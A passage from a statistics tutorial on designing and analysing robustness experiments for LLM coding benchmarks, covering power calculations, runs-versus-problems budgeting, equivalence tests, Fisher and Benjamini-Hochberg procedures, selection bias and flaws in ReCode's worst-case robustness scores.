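| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Each run here is a pass through all 500 tasks, so nine runs for each of the two agents take 9,000 attempts. Stricter standards require more runs. At the median σ, detecting a two-point difference takes 15 runs per agent for 95% power, or 20 for p < 0.001 with 80% power.

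The entries of one or two runs apply only if the evaluator already knows σ, because so few total scores can't be used to estimate it reliably. The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. A standard test found no significant departure from normality in 11 of the 12 configurations, but ten scores are too few for the test to be sensitive.

More importantly, the table answers only the fixed-benchmark question, because it leaves out the choice of problems.

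On the invented benchmark of 200 problems, the within-problem variance of 0.10 gives a σ of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. Detecting a two-point drop on these problems takes 15.7 × 2.2²/2², or about 20 runs per prompt, for a total of 8,000 runs. Detecting a four-point drop takes only five runs per prompt.

### Why new problems need a larger benchmark

For the new-problems question, the smallest detectable drop is still 2.8 standard errors, but the standard error also includes the effect variance (0.02 in the running example).

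| Runs per prompt | Smallest detectable drop, fixed benchmark | Smallest detectable drop, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 9.3 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.8 points |

The last column never falls below 2.8 × √(0.02/200), or 2.8 points, because extra runs do not reduce the effect variance.

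*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives a real example of such a limit. The study compared scores on a set of games before and after revisions of the harness (another word for scaffold). It included 27 separate series of revisions, which play the same role as problems do here. The smallest average change it could detect with 80% power was about 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats would have reduced this only to about 5.9 points, and evaluating every version even ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost.

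Miller gives the formula for the number of problems, which in the notation used here is

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (effect variance + (w1 + w2)/K) / δ²,

where w1 and w2 are again the within-problem variances under the two prompts. To detect a two-point drop on new problems with ten runs per prompt, the running example needs 785 problems. Even with unlimited runs it would need 393.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions when there is no variation between runs. The example uses a variance of 1/9, a misprint for 1/12, and the correct value gives 727 questions. A perturbation test can need far fewer, because a typo usually changes a model's results less than switching to another model does. With an effect variance of 0.02, the same calculation gives 175 questions.

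These formulas assume that the problems are independent of each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured how much precision evaluators lose when problems share a source. On school mathematics problems generated from templates, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

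Both results concern single scores. But a perturbation may also affect tasks from one project similarly, so extra tasks should come from new projects.

### Why averaging helps comparisons more than single scores

Researchers seem to disagree about whether repeated runs are worth the money. Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs on their LeetCode problems could do little for a model's score. Wang found that averaging over runs can make comparisons several times more sensitive.

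Zhou and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score. For the new-problems question, the variance is (between + within)/N with one run and between/N with unlimited runs, so the limit is

1 + within/between.

The median across the models tested was 1.34, and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

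A paired comparison has a different limit. The effect variance replaces the between-problem variance, while the noise from both sets of runs remains, so the limit becomes

1 + (w1 + w2)/effect variance.

| Invented benchmark | Variance that runs can reduce | Variance that runs cannot reduce | Largest reduction in variance | Largest reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate for one prompt | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.9 times | 28% |
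| Difference between two prompts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 11 times | 70% |

So both findings can hold for the same model on the same benchmark. In Wang's measurements, the standard error due to the choice of questions on MATH500 was typically less than half that due to variation between runs, so the limit for comparing two models was above 5. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one to six, which gives a limit of 37. Averaging 36 predictions per task in that comparison would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

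A comparison of one model under two wordings should often resemble this last case. Extra runs help less when the effect variance is large or the temperature is low.

### Dividing a budget between runs and problems

More problems always help with the new-problems question, but somebody has to write them and check their tests. Suppose a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_r. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c_p + K c_r) problems with K runs each. Putting this N into the variance of a single score shows that the evaluator should minimise

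(between + within/K) × (c_p + K c_r).

One part of this product grows with K and another shrinks. Their sum is smallest when

K = √(within × c_p / (between × c_r)),

which is the formula that Zhou and colleagues give. In their data, within/between was about 0.28, so five runs per problem would be the best choice if a problem cost as much as 88 runs. They put the point at which repetition starts to pay at about 3.5 runs per problem, where the formula gives K = 1. Since K must be a whole number, a second run actually reduces the variance only when a problem costs more than about seven runs.

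A paired experiment spends c_p + 2K c_r on each problem, because both prompts need K runs. The variance to minimise contains the effect variance and w1 + w2. The two factors of 2 cancel, which leaves

K = √(within × c_p / (effect variance × c_r)),

where "within" is now the average of w1 and w2. Any cost of writing the perturbed version belongs in c_p.

Suppose a problem in the invented benchmark costs as much as 20 runs. The best design for measuring a single pass rate has about four runs per problem, while the best design for measuring the drop has ten runs per prompt. A budget equal to the cost of 8,000 runs could pay for any of these paired designs:

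| Runs per prompt | Problems | Standard error of the drop, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 364 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 267 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 200 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 133 | 1.5 points |

Halving or doubling the best number of runs makes little difference, so rough cost estimates are good enough. Zhou and colleagues found the same for single scores. Staying with five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems were ten times as expensive as the evaluator had assumed, and by 9% if they were a tenth as expensive.

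When suitable problems already exist and are free to use, the standard error is smallest with as few runs per prompt and as many problems as possible. With 4,000 runs in total, ten runs per prompt on 200 problems give a standard error of 1.4 points, while one run per prompt on 2,000 problems gives 1.0. This works only until the benchmark runs out of problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls in an experiment with multiple-choice questions. The strategy of asking each question once stopped improving when there were no questions left to add, and the remaining calls would have had to go to repeats or other wordings.

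Using at least two runs per prompt also lets an evaluator estimate the within-problem variance, which is needed to calculate both the limit on repetition and the number of runs for the next experiment. Zhou and colleagues consider this a better reason for repetition on their benchmark than the small gain in precision.

### Planning from a pilot

The formulas need variances that the evaluator does not know at first. A small pilot can supply them:

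1. Run the original and perturbed prompts two or three times each, in random order, on all the problems or on a random sample.
2. Estimate w1, w2 and the effect variance from the results.
3. Choose δ, the smallest drop that would matter in practice. The drop measured in the pilot is a poor choice because it is very noisy.
4. Calculate the number of runs for the fixed benchmark, or the number of problems for the new-problems question.

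```
z2 = (1.96 + 0.84) ** 2
runs_fixed = z2 * (w1 + w2) / (N * delta ** 2)
problems_new = z2 * (effect_var + (w1 + w2) / K) / delta ** 2
```

The pilot runs can count toward the final total if the evaluator used them only to estimate variances and the set-up has not changed. But adding runs until the drop becomes significant raises the real false-alarm rate above 5%, because each new check of the p-value is another chance of a false alarm.

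A pilot gives only rough answers. Zhou and colleagues compared the two halves of their problems and found that predicting the limit on repetition from two or three runs gave an average error of 0.18 to 0.27, which is large when the median limit is 1.34.

The effect variance is the hardest part to estimate. With three runs per prompt on all 200 problems of the invented benchmark, the estimate of each within-problem variance has a standard error of about 0.01, which is accurate enough for planning. The estimate of the effect variance has a standard error of about 0.014, which is large compared with the true value of 0.02. An evaluator could easily conclude from a pilot that the effect variance is zero, and would then choose far too few problems.

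If a perturbation lowers the success probability by an amount a on some problems and leaves the others unchanged, the effect variance is δ(a − δ), where δ is the average drop across all problems. For an average drop of two points, the variance is about 0.01 if a = 0.5 and about 0.02 if a = 1, which means each affected problem goes from certain success to certain failure. If the perturbation never helps on any problem, a two-point drop cannot produce a higher variance than this, so 0.02 is a cautious choice for planning. With 0.01 instead, the smallest drop detectable with 200 problems and unlimited runs falls from 2.8 to 2.0 points.

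Published results can replace part of a pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* used ten public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much less precise scores become when 40 tasks come from fewer projects. For a typical submission outside those ten, the predictions were within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects. But public leaderboards rarely include repeated runs or perturbed prompts, so they can't be used to estimate the effect variance.

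### When a drop is not significant

The lack of a significant effect from a perturbation is not enough to show that a model is robust. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026), either there is no meaningful difference, or the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one. If a non-significant result were enough, a careless evaluator could show that almost any model is robust by using few problems and one run.

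Zhou and colleagues found similar pass rates for their two prompts but avoided the mistake of concluding that the prompt had no effect. They noted that with 99 problems, their design could not reliably detect differences below about 5 points.

No experiment can show that a drop is exactly zero. It can show that the drop is smaller than some amount that matters, called the *margin*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a drop as large as the margin, and the other whether they rule out an equally large rise. If both give p < 0.05, the two pass rates are equivalent within the margin. An evaluator can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.)

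Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's performance on the invented benchmark is robust to renamed variables. Before running anything, the evaluator sets a margin of two points, because a smaller drop would not change which model the company uses. The within-problem variances are 0.10 and the effect variance is 0.01. The table shows what the evaluator could conclude from a measured drop of 0.5 points in each of four experiments.

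| Experiment | Question | Standard error | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the drop | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 problems, 1 run per prompt | Fixed benchmark | 3.2 points | 0.87 | −4.7 to 5.7 | Not shown |
| 200 problems, 20 runs per prompt | Fixed benchmark | 0.7 points | 0.48 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Yes |
| 200 problems, 20 runs per prompt | New problems | 1.0 points | 0.62 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Not shown |
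| 400 problems, 20 runs per prompt | New problems | 0.7 points | 0.48 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Yes |

None of the four differences is significant. The highest p-value comes from the weakest experiment, whose results are compatible with a drop of more than five points. With 20 runs per prompt, the evaluator can conclude that renaming lowers the pass rate on these 200 problems by less than two points. The same data narrowly fail to support that conclusion for new problems, and a larger benchmark is needed to determine whether it holds for them.

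Robustness usually concerns only whether performance gets worse, so one of the two tests may be enough. The evaluator then checks only that the upper end of the interval is below the margin. This choice also belongs in the plan written before anyone sees the results.

The number of runs for an equivalence test on a fixed benchmark comes from a formula much like the earlier one. If the true drop is zero,

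K = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² σ² / margin²,

where z_α is 1.64 and z_β/2 is 1.28 for 80% power. The missed-detection rate β appears halved because chance can push the interval past the margin on either side. For a two-point margin on the invented benchmark, this gives 22 runs per prompt. A one-sided test uses z_β instead and needs 16. If the true drop is not zero but 0.5 points, less room remains below the margin and both numbers rise.

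*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies equivalence tests to a similar problem. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then report that its accuracy is practically unchanged. Singh audited 16 such claims and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In one of Singh's experiments, the accuracy of two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 17.7% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, 9.1% in one direction and 8.5% in the other.

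Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points at that flip rate would take 2,730 questions. That number is too low for a two-sided test, because the calculation uses z_β where Lakens uses z_β/2. With 2,730 questions, the power would be 60%, and reaching the intended 80% would take about 3,780. Either way, 1,000 questions were far too few.

The choice of margin largely determines what a successful equivalence test means. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points and found performance in the two languages equivalent for all 12 models it tested this way. For four of them, a paired test also found a significant difference, of up to 4.8 points. Both results can hold because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. But few people would call a loss of almost five points negligible for a coding model, so a ten-point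 margin would support only a weak claim of robustness.

Tomek and colleagues recommend basing the margin on the smallest effect that would change a decision, and justifying it openly. Lakens suggests that researchers who lack such a standard use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This works poorly for robustness claims, because the smallest experiments would get the widest margins.

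The interval is still worth reporting if nobody set a margin beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated from the data as bounds on the effects the experiment rules out, not as proof of equivalence. In the worked case, an evaluator without a planned margin could report that the data rule out a drop of more than 1.7 points on the 200 problems and let readers judge whether that is small enough.

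## Testing single problems and many perturbations

The average drop does not show which problems a perturbation harms. Anyone who wants to repair a prompt template, or find out why a renamed variable causes failures, has to test each problem separately. Each of these tests has far less data than the test of the average, and there are many of them.

### Fisher's exact test for one problem

Suppose a problem passes all ten of its original runs and six of its ten perturbed runs. Fisher's exact test treats the total of 4 failures in 20 runs as fixed. If the perturbation has no effect, those failures were equally likely to fall on any 4 of the 20 runs. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 runs from 20, and in 210 of them all four are perturbed runs, so the probability of this result is 210/4,845, or 0.043. Adding the opposite extreme, in which all four failures are original runs, gives a two-sided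 p-value of 0.087. This is the within-problem permutation test applied to one problem, except that it counts every possible shuffle instead of sampling them.

| Passes in 10 original runs | Passes in 10 perturbed runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.070 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.020 |

With ten runs per prompt, the test detects a drop only if the number of passes falls by at least five when the original always passed or the perturbed version always failed, and by at least six otherwise. Only large effects are likely to produce such a drop. If a perturbation cut the success probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the test would detect it only about 30% of the time.

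The test's false positive rate is also below its nominal 5%, because so few results are possible. When the success probability is 0.5 under both prompts, p falls below 0.05 in only 1.3% of experiments. Boschloo's test, a variant that does not treat the total number of passes as fixed, is more powerful.

When an evaluator tries many perturbations, extra runs of the original prompt add statistical power with relatively few additional runs, because every comparison can use them. If the original passes 50 runs out of 50, a perturbed version that passes seven out of ten gives p = 0.0035. With 20 perturbations at ten runs each, going from 10 to 50 original runs raises the total only from 210 to 250. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check which mathematics problems a model got better at after further training. It pooled eleven evaluations of the model from before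 that training, each with 128 runs per problem. A problem that the model had never solved before the training needed seven correct answers out of 128 afterwards to count as improved when the baseline was one evaluation, but only two when the baseline was all eleven.

Fisher's test assumes that runs of the same problem are independent. Xu and colleagues checked this and found that the variance between their eleven evaluations was 0.97 times what independent runs would produce.

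Running one Fisher test on totals summed across different problems repeats the pooling mistake. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes an experiment on AI code review in which each set-up reviewed eight pieces of code three times. One set-up found the defect in 14 of 24 runs and another in 22 of 24, which gives a Fisher p-value of 0.017. But in 21 of the 32 combinations of code and set-up, the three runs either all succeeded or all failed, so 24 runs provided little more information than eight. A permutation test that treats each piece of code as one unit gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the same counts.

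### False alarms among many tests

A test can produce a false alarm even when the perturbation has no effect, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly with the number of tests. *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) gives this chance as 34% for eight independent tests at the 5% level and 64% for 20. The expected number of false alarms is 0.05 times the number of tests, or three for the 60 tests in an example from *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026).

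Trying 20 perturbations on each of the 200 problems in the invented benchmark takes 4,000 tests. A 5% false-alarm rate could produce 200 false alarms. The actual number would be about 20, because only the 80 problems with a success probability of 0.5 vary and Fisher's test is strict. But a list of 20 apparently harmful typos, each with a significant p-value, would look convincing even if none had any effect.

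When Xu and colleagues tested an unchanged model against itself, 13 of 660 tests gave false positives at p ≤ 0.05. Studies of code robustness often make about this many comparisons. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, which runs thousands of evaluations per model, acknowledges that some of its individual comparisons may be false positives and relies on large trends that recur across settings.

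The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 4,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0000125. The smallest p-value that ten runs per prompt can give is 0.0000108, so only a problem that went from ten passes to none would count as significant.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

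An evaluator who wants a list of problems to investigate can usually accept a few wrong entries. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. To keep it at 5% over m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
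3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit.
4. Declare that result and all those above it significant.

The table applies this to eight invented problems with ten runs per prompt.

| Problem | Passes, original to perturbed | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| B | 10 to 3 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| C | 9 to 3 | 0.0198 | 0.0188 | No |
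| D | 8 to 2 | 0.0230 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| E | 10 to 5 | 0.0325 | 0.0313 | No |
| F | 10 to 6 | 0.0867 | 0.0375 | No |
| G | 6 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.0438 | No |
| H | 7 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.0500 | No |

D has the last p-value within its limit, so A, B, C and D are all significant, even though C narrowly exceeds its own limit. Without a correction, E would be significant too. Under Bonferroni, the limit for every p-value is 0.0063, and only A and B are significant.

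In Python, with the number of passes per problem in two lists:

```
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact, false_discovery_control
p = [fisher_exact([[a, K - a], [b, K - b]])[1]
     for a, b in zip(passes_orig, passes_pert)]
significant = false_discovery_control(p) <= 0.05
```

The three approaches rank in the same order on real data. Gelman and colleagues compared them using data from a programme for premature infants at eight sites. The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with false-discovery control and five with Bonferroni. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, either correction removed all 13 false alarms. The untrained model in that experiment almost never solved 22 of the problems. After it learned from a stronger model, its improvement was significant on 10 of them with Benjamini-Hochberg and 7 with Bonferroni.

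Any correction loses some real effects along with the false ones. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tested methods for finding unknown behaviours in models. A method based on repeated sampling reported 8.0 behaviours on average, of which 2.6 were confirmed. Adding a procedure related to Benjamini-Hochberg cut the average share of false discoveries from 0.59 to 0.10, but also cut the average number of confirmed behaviours to 1.4.

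Correcting for multiple tests can miss far more real failures when there are few runs. In the running example, a perturbation lowers the success probability by 0.5 on 16 of the 200 problems. With ten runs per prompt and no correction, Fisher's test finds about ten of the 16 and raises about one false alarm. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, it finds none of them about four times out of five, because the procedure's first limit is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, and few of the p-values are that small. With 20 runs per prompt, the corrected test finds about 13.

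Dropping every problem whose runs all passed or all failed helps a little, because those problems always have a p-value of 1 and dropping them leaves fewer tests. This introduces no bias, since Fisher's test already treats the total number of passes as fixed.

### Pooling information across problems

Both corrections leave each problem's estimated drop as it was and demand stronger evidence for it. A hierarchical model changes the estimates instead. It treats the effects on different problems as related and pulls each one toward the average, most strongly where the data are noisiest. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In a simple version,

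estimate = average drop + w × (measured drop − average drop)

w = effect variance / (effect variance + noise variance).

Suppose a problem in the running example passes seven of ten runs with the original prompt and three of ten with the perturbed one, a measured drop of 0.4. The average drop is 0.04 and the effect variance is 0.02. If the success probability is near 0.5 under both prompts, the noise variance is (0.25 + 0.25)/10, or 0.05. The weight w is then 0.29, and the estimated drop shrinks to 0.14. With the same pass rates from 50 runs per prompt, the estimated drop would be 0.28.

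Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide software that fits such models directly to passes and fails. For a robustness test, the model for problem i could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_i + b_i × x,

where x is 0 for the original prompt and 1 for the perturbed one, a_i reflects how easy the problem is, and b_i is the effect of the perturbation. The software estimates the spread of the a's and b's across problems together with their individual values. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach especially when there are fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the same software on an agent benchmark, where its estimates of how reasoning affected performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap over groups.

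Partial pooling can also reduce the number of runs needed. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops repeating a problem once the model's behaviour on it is clearly consistent, and uses the remaining runs on problems where the behaviour is erratic. Fisher's test is not valid for results collected this way because the number of runs depends on the outcomes.

Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model usually makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong, and partial pooling reduces both of those errors. Their argument is persuasive when a perturbation slightly changes the odds on most problems, but less so for coding benchmarks on which the model solves many problems every time with either wording.

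The answer also depends on the assumed distribution of effects. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its results assume the prior and the data model are correct. In the running example, 184 effects are zero and 16 are 0.5, which is very different from a bell curve. With a bell-curve prior, a vulnerable problem that goes from ten passes to five would get an estimated drop of about 0.24, about half the true value. A prior with a spike at zero and a few large effects would fit much better.

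### Thousands of changes to one prompt

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) ran a far larger experiment in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. Its two stages call for different statistics. They used the CWEval benchmark, which has one set of tests to check whether a program works and another to check whether it is secure. They tested three main models on 108 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

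They created 18 altered versions of each prompt for every token in it. Six changed one character of the token, six changed three characters, and six replaced the whole token with a similar one. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the language and the model, so a typical task had around 2,000 altered prompts.

The first analysis used temperature 0 and one program per altered prompt. To measure the noise, Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs from each original prompt. The three had different test results in only 2 of 324 cases, so random variation between runs can explain few of the changes they found. But at temperature 0, even a tiny shift in probability can make a program that always passed always fail. A reproducible change in the test result is therefore weak evidence that the success probability changed much.

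In the second analysis, Sternfeld and colleagues addressed this by running every original and altered prompt ten times at temperature 0.8. They compared the counts using two-sided Fisher tests and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately for each combination of model, language and measure. For every model-language pair, a noticeable share of tasks still had at least one alteration with a significant effect.

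This supports the general claim that small alterations can change the success probability under ordinary sampling, and that the first result was not due only to temperature 0. Because the tests were two-sided, the significant effects can include improvements as well as declines.

The number of affected tasks is less certain, because false-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among significant alterations but not among affected tasks. If 1,000 alterations are significant, about 50 may be false, and a single false one could make a task count as affected. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore also show the share of tasks with at least ten significant alterations, a stricter standard.

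Even ten runs per alteration can mislead if every alteration is compared with the same unusually successful set of original runs. A prompt with a success probability of 0.7 passes all ten original runs about 3% of the time. When it does, about 15% of the alterations that have no effect will pass five or fewer of their ten runs, giving p-values of 0.033 or less. With 2,000 such alterations, one lucky set of original runs would produce about 300 small p-values. A larger baseline would remove most of this risk. Sternfeld and colleagues used a "pooled-original baseline", but their appendix does not define it or give its size.

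### Fixed cut-offs

Some studies use a fixed cut-off instead of a test. In *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present CREME, a method that adjusts one layer of a model so that it processes a perturbed prompt more like the original. To evaluate CREME on prompts where a perturbation really does harm, they kept only those whose pass share fell by at least 0.3. They explain that smaller differences might be random and that a cut-off of 0.5 would leave too few prompts.

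Whether a cut-off of 0.3 is high enough depends on the number of runs. The table gives the probability that a perturbation with no effect passes it.

| Success probability under both prompts | 5 runs per prompt | 10 runs per prompt | 20 runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 13% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 3% | 0.2% |

Liu and colleagues do not state how many runs they used for the filter. They mention several completions per prompt and report pass@10 for the original prompts, which requires at least ten completions per prompt. Their temperature of 0.2 should have made results on most problems fairly consistent, so the lower rates in the table are probably closer to their case.

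With ten runs per prompt in the running example, the cut-off would keep about 15 of the 16 vulnerable problems. It would also keep nine or ten unaffected ones, almost 40% of the selected set. Fisher's test at the 5% level would select only ten of the vulnerable problems but, on average, less than one unaffected problem that seemed to get worse. A loose cut-off is therefore reasonable for a first screening if the evaluator checks the selected problems again.

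### Selecting on one set of runs and measuring on another

The runs used to put a problem on the list can't also be used to measure how badly the perturbation harms it. Unaffected problems with a success probability of 0.5 pass the cut-off only when, by chance, they do well in the original runs and poorly in the perturbed ones. On average, the ones on the list passed about 68% of the original runs and 32% of the perturbed runs, an apparent drop of more than 36 points. In new runs, both figures would return to about 50%.

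If an evaluator tests a repair by comparing the repaired model's new runs with the 32% from the screening, even a useless repair will appear to raise the pass rate on these problems by more than half. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 64% on perturbed prompts, but do not say whether the score before the repair came from new runs. If it came from the screening, some of the improvement would be this kind of rebound. But the rebound would raise the scores of every method they tested, so it does not explain why CREME did better than the best alternative, which improved the score by 52%.

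A common form of selection is to retest only the problems that the model solved on one original run. Based on the flip counts in the running example, 14.3% of those problems would fail a second run with no perturbation, and 18.6% fail with the perturbation. An evaluator who takes the original pass rate on these problems to be 100% will report a fall of 18.6 points. The true fall is the difference between the two failure rates, which is 4.3 points.

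The same thing happens in reverse when researchers select problems that a model failed. Xu and colleagues took 25 competition problems that a model had failed in all 128 runs and evaluated the unchanged model again. It solved seven of them at least once. Requiring two correct answers instead of one excluded all seven, but a cut-off that works in one check may still admit random successes. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same unchanged model, 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems met the two-answer requirement.

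The remedy is to select on one set of runs and measure on another:

1. Run the original and perturbed prompts and use the results only to choose problems.
2. Run both versions of the chosen problems again. Rerunning only the perturbed version would leave the original's lucky passes in the comparison.
3. Calculate the drop and the p-values from the new runs alone.

To build one of their test sets, Xu and colleagues used eight runs per problem to pick 1,163 problems of medium difficulty out of 10,999. They then measured the model on those problems with 128 runs each.

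Selecting problems first can also reduce the number of runs. In the running example, screening all 200 problems with ten runs per prompt takes 4,000 runs and leaves about 25 problems. Running each prompt for those problems another 20 times adds about 1,000 runs, for a total of about 5,000. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then corrects for only about 25 tests, and it finds about 15 of the 16 vulnerable problems with few false alarms. Giving every problem 20 runs per prompt would take 8,000 runs and find about 13.

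If the runs already exist and new ones are too expensive, the evaluator can split them at random, select problems using one half, and measure the drop on the other. The evaluator can then swap the halves and average the two estimated drops, which uses all the data. The split has to happen before anyone looks at the results. The same rule applies to choosing perturbations, so the evaluator has to use the second half to measure the drop from whichever perturbation did the most damage in the first.

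## Worst-case robustness scores and greedy decoding

Choosing the most damaging perturbation after seeing the results makes a model look more fragile than it is. Many robustness studies do something similar on every problem by counting it as solved only if the model passes every altered version of the prompt. The best-known scores of this kind come from ReCode. The models in its 2022 experiments are obsolete, but researchers still use its scores. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) applies them to Java, C++ and JavaScript. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) uses one of them to test a system that translates C programs to Rust.

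### ReCode's three scores

For each kind of alteration, such as random typos, Wang and colleagues create s altered versions of every prompt, usually five. In the simplest case the model writes one program per prompt. With N problems, the scores are

Robust Pass = (problems on which all s altered versions pass) / N

Robust Drop = (original pass rate − Robust Pass) / original pass rate

Robust Relative = (losses + gains) / N.

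A loss is a problem that passes with the original prompt and fails with at least one altered version. A gain is a problem that fails with the original prompt and passes with at least one altered version. Here is an invented example with five problems and three altered versions:

| Problem | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | All three pass? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | None |
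| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | No | Loss |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | None |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | No | Gain |
| E | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | No | None |

The original pass rate is 3/5, or 60%. Robust Pass is 2/5, or 40%, so Robust Drop is 20/60, or 33%. Robust Relative is 2/5, or 40%. But the altered prompts passed in 9 of 15 runs, which is also 60%, so the average pass rate did not fall.

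Wang and colleagues use an even stricter rule when they combine several kinds of alteration. A model is robust to docstring changes only if it passes every version of all ten kinds. Three of the ten always produce the same text and need only one version each, so 38 programs have to pass. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems with the original prompts and 12.8% under this rule, a Robust Drop of 58%. The largest drop for any single kind of docstring change was 42%.

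### Scores when the perturbation does nothing

Suppose the model samples its programs at random and solves a problem with probability 0.8, whichever version of the prompt it receives. All five altered versions then pass with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, while a single run on the original passes 80% of the time. Comparing the two figures suggests a large loss of robustness, even though the alterations have no effect on the model's success rate.

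In general, if the alterations have no effect, the chance that all s versions pass is p^s. Averaged over problems, this is the pass^s of the unchanged prompt. The Robust Drop to expect from a perturbation that does nothing is therefore about

1 − pass^s / pass@1.

Repeated runs of unaltered prompts show how large this effect can be. The table applies the formula to the invented benchmark of 200 problems, whose success probabilities are 1, 0.5 or 0, and to two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

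| | pass@1 | pass^5 | Robust Drop with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented benchmark | 70.0% | 51.3% | 27% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 55% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 23% |

These agents' prompts were unchanged. Even if five altered versions of the prompts made no difference, DeepSWE-preview would seem to lose more than half of its ability and look more than twice as fragile as Devstral-2.

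A significance test does not help if it compares the same two quantities. On the invented benchmark, with five ineffective alterations, about 39 problems pass the original run but fail at least one of the five altered versions, and about one problem fails the original run but passes all five. McNemar's test would return a p-value far below 0.000001. The two rates do differ, but they differ because passing once is easier than passing five times.

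Wang and colleagues say they use several versions to reduce variance, since many of their alterations are random. Averaging the results of five versions would reduce it, but requiring all five to pass turns the variation between runs into a lower score.

Robust Relative has a similar problem. If the alterations do nothing, the original run and the s altered runs are simply s + 1 runs of equivalent prompts. A problem avoids being counted as a change only if all of these runs pass or all of them fail. The expected share of changed problems is therefore the average of

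1 − p^(s+1) − (1 − p)^(s+1),

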